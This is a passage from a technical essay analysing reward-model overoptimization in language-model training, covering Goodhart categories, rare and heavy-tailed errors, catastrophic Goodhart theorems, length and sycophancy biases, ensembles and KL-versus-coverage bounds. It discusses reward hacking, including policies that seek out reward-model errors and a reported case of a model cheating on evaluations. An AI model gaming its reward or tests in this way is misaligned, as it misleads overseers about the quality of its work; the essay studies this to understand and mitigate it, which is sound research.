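But the policy is not fixed in advance. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning select responses by their proxy reward, r + Δ, so they favour responses with large positive errors as well as good responses. Optimisation therefore creates much of the match between policy and errors that the adversary creates in the proof. It can only find errors that exist, though, so the loss depends on which kinds of errors arise by chance.

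### Ordinary noise

Gao and colleagues analysed the simplest case, in which the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, the average gold reward of responses with a given proxy reward is

E[r | r̂] = E[r] + (r̂ − E[r̂]) · Var(r) / (Var(r) + Var(Δ)).

They also proved an approximate version for noise of any shape that stays within narrow limits. The fraction at the end is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from gold reward. If noise and gold reward vary equally, a response with a proxy score two points above average has a gold reward one point above average, in expectation. If the noise has nine times the variance, the expected gain is only 0.2 points. The fraction is never negative, so more selection always means more gold reward, though the gain is smaller than the proxy score suggests.

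The same is true of any independent noise whose density has a concave logarithm, a family that includes the normal, uniform and two-sided exponential distributions. With such noise, a higher proxy reward always makes higher gold rewards more likely, whatever the distribution of gold reward, so the noise can't produce a decline. Gao and colleagues measured a fall in gold reward and concluded that either the noise broke the assumptions of the formula or something other than noise was involved.

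They described the alternatives using Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 classification of Goodhart effects. *Regressional* Goodhart is the shrinkage in the formula above. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves the responses outside the range where the proxy was reliable. *Causal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy rewards a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. *Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when the policy actively manipulates the proxy.

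Gao and colleagues expected the causal kind to look much like noise in their data, and they attributed the decline mainly to the extremal kind. Neither kind needs an adversary. But naming a category doesn't establish how large the loss would be, or whether errors unrelated to quality could cause it.

### Rare, large errors

A small change to the noise model can produce a decline. Suppose the gold reward is standard normal, and the reward model overrates one response in 1,000, chosen at random, by 8 and scores the rest exactly right. The mean squared error is 8²/1,000 = 0.064, the same as in the earlier Gaussian example.

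| N | Gold reward | Gold reward with a perfect proxy | Gap between proxy and gold | Ceiling on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.52 | 1.54 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 2.27 | 2.51 | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.37 | 3.24 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 8.0 | 18 |

Gold reward peaks at about 2.3 near N = 140 and then loses more than half of its gain. At N = 1,000, a batch has a 63% chance of containing at least one overrated response. Best-of-N nearly always picks such a response, because the best correctly scored one has a reward of only about 3. The true quality of an overrated response averages zero, like that of any ordinary draw. In the 37% of batches with no errors, best-of-N gets the full 3.24. Those batches contribute 1.19 to the average gold reward. The other 0.18 comes from batches with several overrated responses, because best-of-N picks the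 best of them.

The gap of 5.1 is 25 times the 0.20 that Gaussian noise with the same mean squared error produces, and about 90% of the worst-case ceiling. That percentage doesn't depend on the choice of 8. If errors occur at random with a small probability p and are large enough to win whenever they occur, the gap divided by the ceiling is about (1 − e^(−Np))/√(Np/2). This ratio peaks at 0.90 when N is about 1.3/p. Random errors can therefore bring the gap close to the ceiling at one level of selection, even though nobody chose them for that level.

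The fault would be hard to detect with ordinary validation. This reward model misranks a pair only when the worse response is overrated, which happens in about 1 in 1,000 random pairs. Its accuracy is therefore 99.9%, compared with 92% for the Gaussian example. On a validation set as large as that of Gao and colleagues, it would make about ten mistakes.

For the loss to occur, the errors have to be large as well as rare. In this model, the average gold reward at proxy reward x is x − h·w(x), where h is the size of the error and w(x) is the probability that a response with that proxy reward is overrated. Its slope is 1 − h²·w(1 − w). Since w(1 − w) never exceeds ¼, the slope can't be negative unless h is greater than 2. Errors of up to two standard deviations of gold reward therefore never make best-of-N worse as N grows, however often they occur. With h = 8, the average gold reward rises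 to about 4 as the proxy reward increases, falls to about −2.5 as overrated responses become the majority, and then rises again.

The example differs from the measurements in that last climb. At N = 10,000 a batch contains about ten overrated responses, and best-of-N picks the best of them. By N = 60,000 the gold reward is back to about 2.3. The curve Gao and colleagues fitted over the same range has no such recovery. If errors came in many different sizes, the recovery would be delayed, because larger errors would keep appearing as N grew. Whether it ever came would depend on how quickly errors become rarer as their size increases.

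### Heavy and light tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, made this dependence precise. They call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and the normal distribution is light-tailed.

By Theorem 1, if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy. The proof raises the total probability of responses with reward above a threshold t from q to c/t, so that these responses contribute at least c to the average. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/q), which approaches zero as t increases because log(1/q) grows more slowly than t under a heavy tail.

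Suppose that a response from the reference policy has probability 1/t³ of scoring above t, so one in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time raises the average reward by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference policy. If it instead produces responses scoring above a million one time in 100,000, the gain is still at least 10 points and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If the probability is e^(−t) rather than 1/t³, the same gain requires a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

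Theorem 2 shows that in the light-tailed case, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average reward, and the gain in reward vanishes as the divergence goes to zero. Theorem 3 extends the heavy-tailed result to language models. A language model writes one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text, so a suitable policy can reproduce any distribution over finished responses, including the one in Theorem 1.

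Together these theorems imply what Kwa and colleagues call *catastrophic Goodhart*. If gold reward is light-tailed but errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, there is a sequence of policies whose proxy reward grows without limit while their KL divergence from the reference policy shrinks to zero. By Theorem 2, their gold reward in the limit is no higher than the reference policy's.

None of these three theorems assumes that the error is independent of gold reward, but they prove only that such policies exist. The worst case is now taken over policies instead of errors. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that these policies are only one of many families that score highly, and that training would more likely send both the proxy reward and the KL divergence to infinity.

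Their other three theorems describe specific methods of optimisation, and all three require the error to be independent of the gold reward. Under Theorem 4, which concerns the tilted policy, if error and gold reward are both light-tailed and gold reward has no upper limit, gold reward grows without limit as the penalty goes to zero. Theorems 5 and 6 concern a policy that draws from the reference policy and keeps only responses with a proxy reward above a threshold, which is close to what best-of-N does. Under Theorem 5, if the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of the gold reward, the average gold reward returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high proxy reward is then by far most likely to combine a very large error with an ordinary gold reward. Under Theorem 6, if the error's tail thins faster than any exponential, the average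 gold reward instead grows without limit.

The rare-error example fits this pattern. Its error never exceeds 8, so its tail is as light as possible. Gold reward eventually grows without limit, but it loses more than half its gain on the way. The theorems describe only what happens as N goes to infinity, so light tails don't rule out a decline at the values of N that people use.

### What independent errors cannot do

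Rare or heavy-tailed errors can thus make gold reward rise and then fall without an adversary, but as long as the errors are independent of gold reward, its average can't fall below the reference policy's. Among responses with the same error, a higher proxy reward means a higher gold reward, so a method that favours higher proxy rewards can't lower the group's average gold reward. Independence means that every such group starts with the reference policy's average, so the overall average can't end below it.

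*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an Alignment Forum post that preceded the paper by Kwa and colleagues, explains that its analysis does not cover utility falling to minus infinity because that doesn't happen under its assumptions. The choice to assume that error and utility are independent was deliberate, because earlier work had already shown that pursuing one goal can damage another, and the more interesting question was whether optimisation could fail even when the two were unrelated.

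At least one measured decline fell below this floor. In the mathematics experiments of Huang, Block and colleagues, best-of-N with the weakest reward model ended below the base model's accuracy for all four base models. Unless sampling noise accounts for all four shortfalls, errors independent of correctness cannot explain them, however heavy their tails. This reward model must have tended to overrate wrong answers more than right ones, at least near the top of its ranking.

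For the tilted policy, independence also rules out any fall in gold reward, even when errors are rare and enormous. The policy reweights each response by e^(ηr̂), with η = 1/λ as before, and this factor splits into e^(ηr)·e^(ηΔ). So if r and Δ are independent under the reference policy, they stay independent under the tilted policy, and gold reward has the same distribution as it would with a perfect proxy at the same η. The covariance that sets the slope of the gold-reward curve then equals the variance of gold reward, which is never negative.

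In the rare-error example, the tilted policy with η = 1 produces overrated responses 75% of the time. Its average gold reward is 1, the same as with a perfect proxy, but the errors raise the KL divergence from 0.5 to 5.1 nats. A larger η raises the gold reward further. Under best-of-N, by contrast, the gold reward falls between N = 140 and N = 1,000, because a batch of that size rarely contains more than one or two overrated responses to choose from. The tilted policy reweights all possible responses, so it can favour overrated responses with high gold reward.

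Truly heavy tails are an exception, because the normalising constant Z is then infinite and no tilted policy exists. But real responses have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them and the rewards have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues note that a reward model can at most behave as if it were heavy-tailed over the relevant range.

Gao and colleagues measured declines under reinforcement learning as well as best-of-N. To the extent that a trained policy resembles the tilted policy, those declines can't come from independent errors. Kwa and colleagues similarly suspect that error and gold reward were dependent in the 2022 experiments, because the open reward models they measured appeared to have light tails, which together with independence should have prevented overoptimization. They don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors.

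Light-tailed errors with mean zero at every level of gold reward can still do damage if their spread depends on gold reward. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, gold reward is standard normal and the reward model is exactly right except for responses with a gold reward between −1 and 1, whose scores receive normal noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. As the threshold on proxy reward rises, nearly all the responses that pass come from this noisy band, so their average gold reward does not grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It is actually 1, because the better responses in the band need less noise to pass, but their point still holds.

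If the noisy band lies between −3 and −2 instead, gold reward rises at first but then falls towards a limit of −2, far below where it started. A reward model could therefore produce a severe loss just by scoring bad responses less consistently than good ones, even if it had no bias in favour of bad responses and no adversary chose its errors.

Other work on Goodhart's law also finds that the tail of the error matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines which form occurs. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the assumption that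 goal and discrepancy are independent. They report that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed, and they construct a case with a heavy-tailed discrepancy in which overoptimization occurs. The noisy-band examples show that the light-tailed result can't hold for every kind of dependence, so it must rest on further conditions.

### Dependence from omitted features

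*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a simple mechanism that can create dependence between error and quality. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and prefers higher values of each, but a resource constraint prevents all of them from being high at once. The machine's objective includes only some of the attributes.

Their first theorem is that if optimisation converges to a point, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise an included one.

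Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers measure only revenue and engagement, so their proxy is the sum of those two. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement at first raises the total, which reaches its maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. If the shift continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 and the other two are at 0, the total falls to 14.1. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

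In this model nobody chooses the omission with the optimiser in mind, and the result doesn't depend on the optimisation algorithm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss must grow without limit under two conditions. Roughly, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The example with a floor at zero fails the second condition, so its loss stops at 14.1.

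Gao and colleagues remarked that the curves in this work look very similar to theirs, and compared the extremal Goodhart effect to a proxy that ignores relevant features. The comparison is plausible but loose. A reward model takes the whole response as input, so it doesn't omit accuracy or clarity the way the recommendation system omits diversity. It may give them too little weight, or no longer detect them in unfamiliar text. It is also unclear whether a language model faces a fixed budget, since a better answer can be both clearer and more accurate. Where there is a real trade-off, such as between completeness and brevity, the theoretical model explains why optimising a proxy too far would generally do harm, not just in contrived cases.

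### A bound on the average case

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) replace the adversary with chance, drawing both the gold reward and the environment at random. A designer who knows the gold reward but not the environment supplies a proxy. A highly capable agent then learns the environment and maximises the proxy.

Marklund and colleagues compare a policy chosen with no information to a capable agent that maximises an arbitrary reward. The uninformed policy, such as an untrained neural network controlling a robot, is useless but mostly harmless, since the robot just falls over. The capable agent could rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They assume that this is much worse, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold v set between the performance levels of the two.

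Their main theorem bounds the information that a safe proxy must contain. If the average gold reward is to reach v, then

information in the proxy about the gold reward ≥ (1/a) · D(v ‖ b).

Here a is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which an informed agent could bring about any one outcome. D is the KL divergence between coins that land heads with probabilities v and b, where b is slightly above what an arbitrary objective would achieve. The factor 1/a arises because the designer doesn't know which good outcomes will be attainable and has to describe enough of them to include one that is.

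If v = 0.5, b = 0.01 and a is one in a million, the proxy must contain about 2.3 million bits. A preference label conveys at most one bit, so a designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a coding agent, 1/a might be in the millions or billions, and a single outcome could take terabytes to describe.

Unlike the √(N·ε²) bound, this result concerns an average, so it shows that the loss doesn't require a contrived problem. It doesn't prove that catastrophe is highly probable in any particular case. It also relies on the strong assumption that the gold rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. Reward models are useful only because some outcomes do give information about others. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes and none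 between them. The bound then depends on how attainable each group is. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may help little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

The theorem's bound is also weak in the setting where overoptimization was measured. A language model can produce any response to a known prompt with certainty, so a equals 1 and the requirement shrinks to 2.3 bits. If one instead treats the prompt as part of the unknown environment, 1/a is roughly the number of equally likely prompts. The theorem then correctly implies that a reward model unable to generalise between prompts would need separate information about each one, but this doesn't explain why one that does generalise fails under heavy optimisation.

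Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can help. Under a mild condition, for any positive limit on information, some proxy within that limit lets the agent do better than the best uninformed policy, given a suitable KL penalty. Together with the catastrophe under full optimisation, this gives a gain followed by a loss, but the results don't determine where the loss begins or how steep it is.

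### Policies that look for errors

So far the optimiser has found errors only by selecting on the score. A policy that understood its reward model could deliberately seek out the responses that the reward model misjudges most, which would make the adversary in the proofs much less artificial. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this and warned that their fitted curves might no longer hold once models could. METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models, detected a higher rate of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, but these were software tasks with no learned reward model.

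## Are the errors of real reward models of the harmful kind?

Reward models learn many of their errors from patterns in the training data. If people tend to choose the longer of two answers, the reward model learns to reward length. It may also learn to reward formatting, a confident tone, or agreement with the user (sycophancy). Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list all of these among the features that policies exploit. They argue that a single score can't represent everything people want, so it favours features that are easy to detect.

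This is the basis of the second objection. The proofs allow large errors on whichever responses make the theorem true. A length bonus changes gradually as responses get longer and is much the same on every prompt, and developers can find it by plotting score against length. If real errors look like this, we may learn little about them from bounds that allow arbitrary errors.

But structure can also make errors more harmful. A policy has to find an isolated error by chance, and finding one on one prompt doesn't help on the next. If the reward model gives a bonus for length, every additional sentence raises the score, so optimisation pushes in the same direction on every prompt. Whether this harms true quality depends on how length and quality are related among the responses the policy ends up giving.

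### How a length bonus can bend the curve

Suppose that quality depends on substance, q, and length, s. Among the reference policy's responses to a prompt, the two are independent and standard normal, with s measured from the average length. Readers like answers that are somewhat longer than average, but not very long ones:

gold reward: r = q + s − 0.4s²

proxy reward: r̂ = q + s

The best length is 1.25 standard deviations above average. Beyond 2.5 standard deviations above average, a response is worse than one of average length with the same substance. The reward model has learned the trend that holds near the average and continued it as a straight line. It still ranks about 92% of random pairs correctly, as in the earlier example with Gaussian noise.

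Under the tilted policy, q and s both have mean η and variance 1, where η is again the inverse of the penalty strength. The KL divergence is η², and the average gold reward changes by 2η − 0.4η². Therefore

gain in gold reward = 2√KL − 0.4·KL.

This is the formula Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-N, with α = 2 and β = 0.4. Gold reward peaks at 6.25 nats and returns to its starting level at 25 nats. Best-of-N follows a similar curve in this example and peaks near N = 3,000.

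The example shows that a simple, smooth error can produce a curve of the right shape without an adversary, rare errors or heavy tails. It doesn't derive the 2022 formula, because the linear loss comes from choosing normal distributions and a squared penalty.

The squared term is essential for gold reward to rise and then fall. If gold and proxy reward had a joint normal distribution, each additional point of proxy reward would change gold reward by the same amount, however hard one optimised. If that change were negative, the reward model would rank fewer than half of ordinary pairs correctly, and validation would reveal the problem. For a learned bias to produce a rise followed by a fall, the relation between the feature and quality must change somewhere between ordinary responses and heavily selected ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025),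 a survey, identifies generalisation to unseen prompts, responses and policies as the central obstacle in reward modelling, so such changes are plausible.

### What the distribution of scores reveals

Kwa and colleagues, whose theorems make the outcome depend on the tail of the error, also measured the tails of two open reward models, Starling 7B and a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model built on Pythia. Both had done reasonably well on the RewardBench benchmark.

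The researchers used each model to score 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Llama 2 7B-chat to generate 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and scored these with Starling. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions, and used the Hill estimator, which should stabilize if the tail follows a power law.

The Pythia model's scores for random strings looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores for the Llama sequences. For the Llama sequences, the Hill estimator didn't stabilize, and the upper tail was lighter than an exponential distribution's. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and one outlier on the exponential plot could indicate a heavy tail, but the Hill estimator was consistent with a light one. Kwa and colleagues gave more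 weight to the Llama sequences because Llama is a more realistic reference policy than a generator of random tokens.

That is reasonable, but the random strings are gibberish, so their true quality presumably hardly varies and nearly all the variation in their scores is error. The tail of their scores, which gave the one ambiguous result, is therefore fairly direct evidence about the tail of the error, though on text that no sensible policy would produce.

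The score for the Llama sequences mixes quality and error. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a light-tailed score could be the sum of heavy-tailed quality and heavy-tailed error, but consider this unusual. A more ordinary problem is that light-tailed errors can also do harm. In the length example, the proxy reward is exactly normal, so it would pass all of these tests, yet gold reward eventually falls without limit. If the score is light-tailed, the reward model is unlikely to give any response an enormous score, but it may still give bad responses high scores.

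The Llama test counts against the rare-error example, in which the reward model overrates one response in 1,000 by eight standard deviations. Such a model would have produced about 16 extreme scores among the 16,000 sequences, and the plots would have shown them. If the rate were one in 100,000, the sample would probably contain no extreme scores, but 45% of best-of-60,000 batches would contain at least one.

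Kwa and colleagues suggest that policies that seek high errors may activate features in the reward model that people dislike. They don't test this, and say more research is needed on why high-error responses have low quality.

### Right and wrong answers near the top

Mathematics problems allow a more direct test, because one can check whether the highest-scoring answers are correct. In an appendix, Huang, Block and colleagues take Gemma 2 2B's answers to a single grade-school problem and plot their scores under each of the four reward models in their experiments, with separate distributions for correct and incorrect answers.

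With ARMO-RM, the largest of the four, the highest-scoring answer was correct, so best-of-N with a large enough N always picks a correct answer to this problem. Huang and colleagues conclude that their assumptions may sometimes be too pessimistic, and that their remedy, which deliberately lowers reward estimates, may be too cautious when the reward model already underrates answers. This result comes from only one problem, although they call it representative.

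Their accuracy tables give broader evidence, covering 11 combinations of base model and task across grade-school mathematics, harder mathematics, and university-level mathematics and chemistry. Best-of-8,192 was more accurate than the base model in all 11 combinations with three of the reward models, but less accurate in nine with the weakest reward model.

The losses are unlikely to be due to chance. All four losses on grade-school mathematics exceed two standard errors, and so does a 20% loss for Mistral 7B on the harder mathematics problems. This supports the earlier inference that the weakest reward model favoured wrong answers near the top of its ranking.

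All the reward models ranked answers from the same base models, so the base models' answers don't explain the difference. On the harder problems, the weakest reward model lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy by 20%, while another raised it by 133%. Whether the relation between proxy and gold reward reverses among the answers with the highest proxy reward can therefore depend on the reward model.

### Errors that reward models share

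Another way to study structure is to train several reward models and see where they agree. Write the error of model j on response y as B(y) + E_j(y), where B is the part that all the models share and E_j is particular to one of them. If the individual parts have mean zero and are uncorrelated, the average of k models has

mean squared error = E[B²] + E[E_j²]/k.

Averaging reduces the second term but not the first. If half of an error of 0.064 is shared, averaging five models reduces the error to 0.038, and adding more models can't reduce it below 0.032. Disagreement between the models doesn't reveal the shared part either, because subtracting one score from another cancels B.

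*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tests how much ensembles of proxy reward models help when a 7B gold model provides the labels. The researchers trained the five proxies in each ensemble on the same 46,000 prompts, varying only the random seed, which changed the order of the data and the starting values of the final layer. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

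They combined the five scores in three ways: taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty proportional to the variance from the mean. With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-N sampling up to N = 12,500 (a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats), all three improved the final gold reward over the average single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Taking the lowest score or penalising variance prevented any visible overoptimization, but the mean still overoptimized with noisy labels.

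Under PPO without a KL penalty, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. With a single proxy reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold reward.

In the experiment, the policy also moved towards responses on which the proxies disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance between the five proxies' scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimised their mean, but only by about 20% when the objective penalised variance. Much of the harmful error in this setting was therefore specific to individual proxies.

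Some structured errors don't show up in the synthetic setup, however. If the gold model has a bias towards long answers and the proxies learn it from the labels, longer answers count as better. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from differences between the proxy and the gold model, such as a proxy extending a trend beyond the range where the gold model follows it.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preferences and varied the reward models more thoroughly. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without factual errors. For the news task, they trained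 the reward models on data about whether one text follows from another, rather than on preferences.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But on the first two tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses out of 16 more than half the time, at every model size. When one reward model was used to select a response, others from the same pretraining run also overrated it, so their errors came partly from pretraining and not just from the preference data.

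Ensembles from different pretraining runs were more useful for this reason. With the largest reward models, best-of-N summaries selected by the ensemble's mean score beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for the average single reward model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the errors of the models it was judging.

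In some reinforcement learning runs, the judge's score fell while the training objective kept improving, most often with single reward models. With ensembles from different pretraining runs, the score fell only at the smallest reward model size. A second judge, a prompted PaLM 2 model not trained on these preferences, detected more reward hacking than the first.

Eisenstein and colleagues then identified five changes in the responses that the ensembles failed to prevent:

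| Task | Change during training | In the preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | Answers in list format rose to about 50% | About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled | Preferred summaries were slightly longer |
| Reddit summaries | Copying from the post doubled, measured by the longest sequence of characters that appears in the same order, with or without gaps, in both texts | Preferred summaries copied slightly more |
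| News summaries | Summaries became much shorter | No preference data |
| News summaries | Fewer summaries contained numbers | No preference data |

In the Reddit task, people slightly preferred longer summaries, and optimisation made summaries far longer than either the preferred or the rejected ones. This is the same kind of extrapolation as in the length example. The lists are harder to explain, because they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. The reward models may have learned to reward some other feature that accompanies lists, or kept a tendency from pretraining.

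The news summarization task resembles the omitted-attribute model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. The reward measures whether a summary is consistent with the article but not whether it is informative, and a summary with less information has fewer chances to be inconsistent. All the reward models led to less informative summaries, and ensembles gave only small improvements on this task.

Eisenstein and colleagues argue that ensembles of reward models estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse responses but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can therefore move into a region where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and penalising disagreement doesn't help there because their scores agree.

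Shared errors of this kind are systematic, so averaging can't remove them. But they may not be misspecification errors, which would remain even with unlimited data. All members of an ensemble learned from the same comparisons, so a gap or an accidental pattern in that dataset would affect them all. More or better data might correct the resulting errors.

These reward models are also small and old, with at most 3 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size for current models. But the gap between the scores of the reward model used for selection and those of independently pretrained models didn't disappear as the reward models grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

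### Accuracy among the highest-scoring responses

Developers usually compare reward models by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. RM-Bench, a benchmark covering chat, code, mathematics and safety, uses this measure. Pairwise accuracy is poorly suited to predicting overoptimization. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include a response from the top thousandth of the reward model's ranking, so getting all of those pairs wrong would lower its accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points. But best-of-1,000 sampling picks its response from that top thousandth 63% of the time.

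*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, says that a good benchmark should correlate with the performance of policies trained on the reward model. Accuracy alone doesn't guarantee this, as Raychev and colleagues found with their reasoning judges.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that performance depends on how accurate the proxy is in the "high-value region", where good responses are concentrated, and that global measures of error miss this. It studies rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a response should meet. A rubric can reduce some stylistic biases, because a criterion such as naming the correct drug gives no credit for a confident tone.

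The argument fits the formula for best-of-N, which moves nearly all the weight to the top of the proxy's ranking. But accuracy on good responses isn't enough, because a bad response can also receive a high score. In the rare-error example, the reward model scores 99.9% of excellent responses exactly right, yet selection still loses more than half its gain. Predicting a decline requires the average gold reward of the responses that the proxy ranks highest, including any bad ones.

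*Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a check of this kind as an audit to run before deployment. It uses calibration in the tail of the score distribution as a signal of reward hacking at a finite N. The audit requires independent verification of true quality, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for essays or advice, where people rely on reward models because they can't easily check quality themselves.

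Structure may also make errors easier to detect. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The paper also finds that the policy's internal activations differ clearly between eight overoptimized responses and eight normal ones. If overoptimized responses generally have a recognisable pattern, developers could monitor for it during training, but 16 responses are too few to show that they do.

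### When a bias reverses the relationship

Lists and apologies differ from length in that a response either has them or doesn't. Suppose such a feature lowers quality by h and raises the proxy reward by b, and is independent of the rest of the response's quality, q. Then r = q − hf and r̂ = q + bf, where f is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. If q is normal with variance 1 and a share p of the current policy's responses have the feature, the covariance that sets the slope of the gold-reward curve is

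Cov(r, r̂) = 1 − h·b·p(1 − p).

Since p(1 − p) is at most ¼, gold reward can fall under the tilted policy only if h·b is greater than 4. For a format that lowers quality by half a standard deviation and earns a bonus of one, h·b is 0.5. Each point of proxy reward still brings at least 0.7 points of gold reward, so this bias only flattens the curve. If h and b were both 3, gold reward would fall while p rose from about 13% to 87%. It would then rise again, because optimisation can't add much more of the feature once most responses have it.

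Several small biases can together reverse the slope even if one alone can't. With effects of the same size as in the list example, this would take more than eight independent features, all spreading through the responses at the same time. Length and copying can each reverse the slope alone because they can keep increasing. In the length example, the covariance is 2 − 0.8η, which becomes negative at the peak and keeps falling.

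By this reasoning, the drift towards lists that Eisenstein and colleagues measured probably flattens the curve, unless lists are much worse for readers than they appear. The growth in length and copying could cause a lasting decline if it continues past the point where readers benefit. Shorter news summaries could also cause a lasting decline, but a judge that measures only factual consistency wouldn't detect it.

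The harm from sycophancy depends on the prompt, because agreement and quality go together when the user is right. When the user is wrong, agreeing can turn a correct answer into an incorrect one, so even a moderate bonus for agreement may reverse the ranking of answers on that prompt. Across many prompts, the effect depends on how often users are wrong and how strongly the reward model favours agreement. The total loss is limited because a policy can't agree with more mistaken users once it agrees with all of them.

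These are inferences from simple models. The studies of human preferences measured the spread of these features and, in some runs, a decline in judged quality. But they didn't vary one feature while holding the rest of the response fixed, so the decline could have come from length, lists or something nobody measured. The clearest measured reversal is still the weakest reward model's preference for wrong answers in mathematics, and its cause is unknown.

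## Do KL-regularised policies reach the responses on which the bounds depend?

The worst-case bounds permit a large loss only if the coverage coefficient is large. The remaining objection is that the KL penalty keeps this coefficient small. Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), explains that the penalty is large when the new model puts substantial probability on responses that are unlikely under the original model. Trained policies may therefore never produce the responses whose errors the proofs depend on.

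### A small KL divergence with a huge coverage coefficient

Suppose the reference policy gives some response with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰. A new policy gives it with probability 0.01 and scales down everything else to make room. Then

KL = 0.01 · log(0.01 · e¹⁰⁰) + 0.99 · log 0.99 ≈ 0.94 nats

C = 0.01² · e¹⁰⁰ + 0.99² ≈ 2.7 × 10³⁹.

Best-of-6 has almost the same KL divergence, 0.96 nats, but a coverage coefficient of only 3.3.

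The two measures differ so much because KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π_ref, while the coverage coefficient C averages the ratio itself. The logarithm turns a ratio of e⁹⁵ into 95, and multiplying by 0.01 leaves less than one nat. The *chi-squared divergence*, the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference policy's responses, equals C − 1, so keeping it small guarantees good coverage. A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee good coverage, because KL divergence only bounds C from below. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithm, so C is at least e^KL, and a large KL divergence therefore means poor coverage.

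The coverage coefficient is also hard to measure. If we drew 100 responses from the new policy and averaged their ratios, 37% of the time we would miss the strange response and so estimate C at 0.99.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues conclude that KL regularisation is "too weak to prevent overfitting". They replace the KL penalty with one based mainly on the chi-squared divergence, which limits the reward model's error through the Cauchy–Schwarz ceiling. They argue that without such caution, an algorithm's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy it might choose, even when the data cover a good policy well.

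Their mathematics is right, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't imply a loss. If gold rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy in the example can lose at most 0.01 compared with the reference policy, because it gives the strange response only 1% of the time. More generally, let A be any set of responses with total probability p under the reference policy. Grouping responses into those inside and outside A can't increase the KL divergence, and it follows that

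π(A) ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/p).

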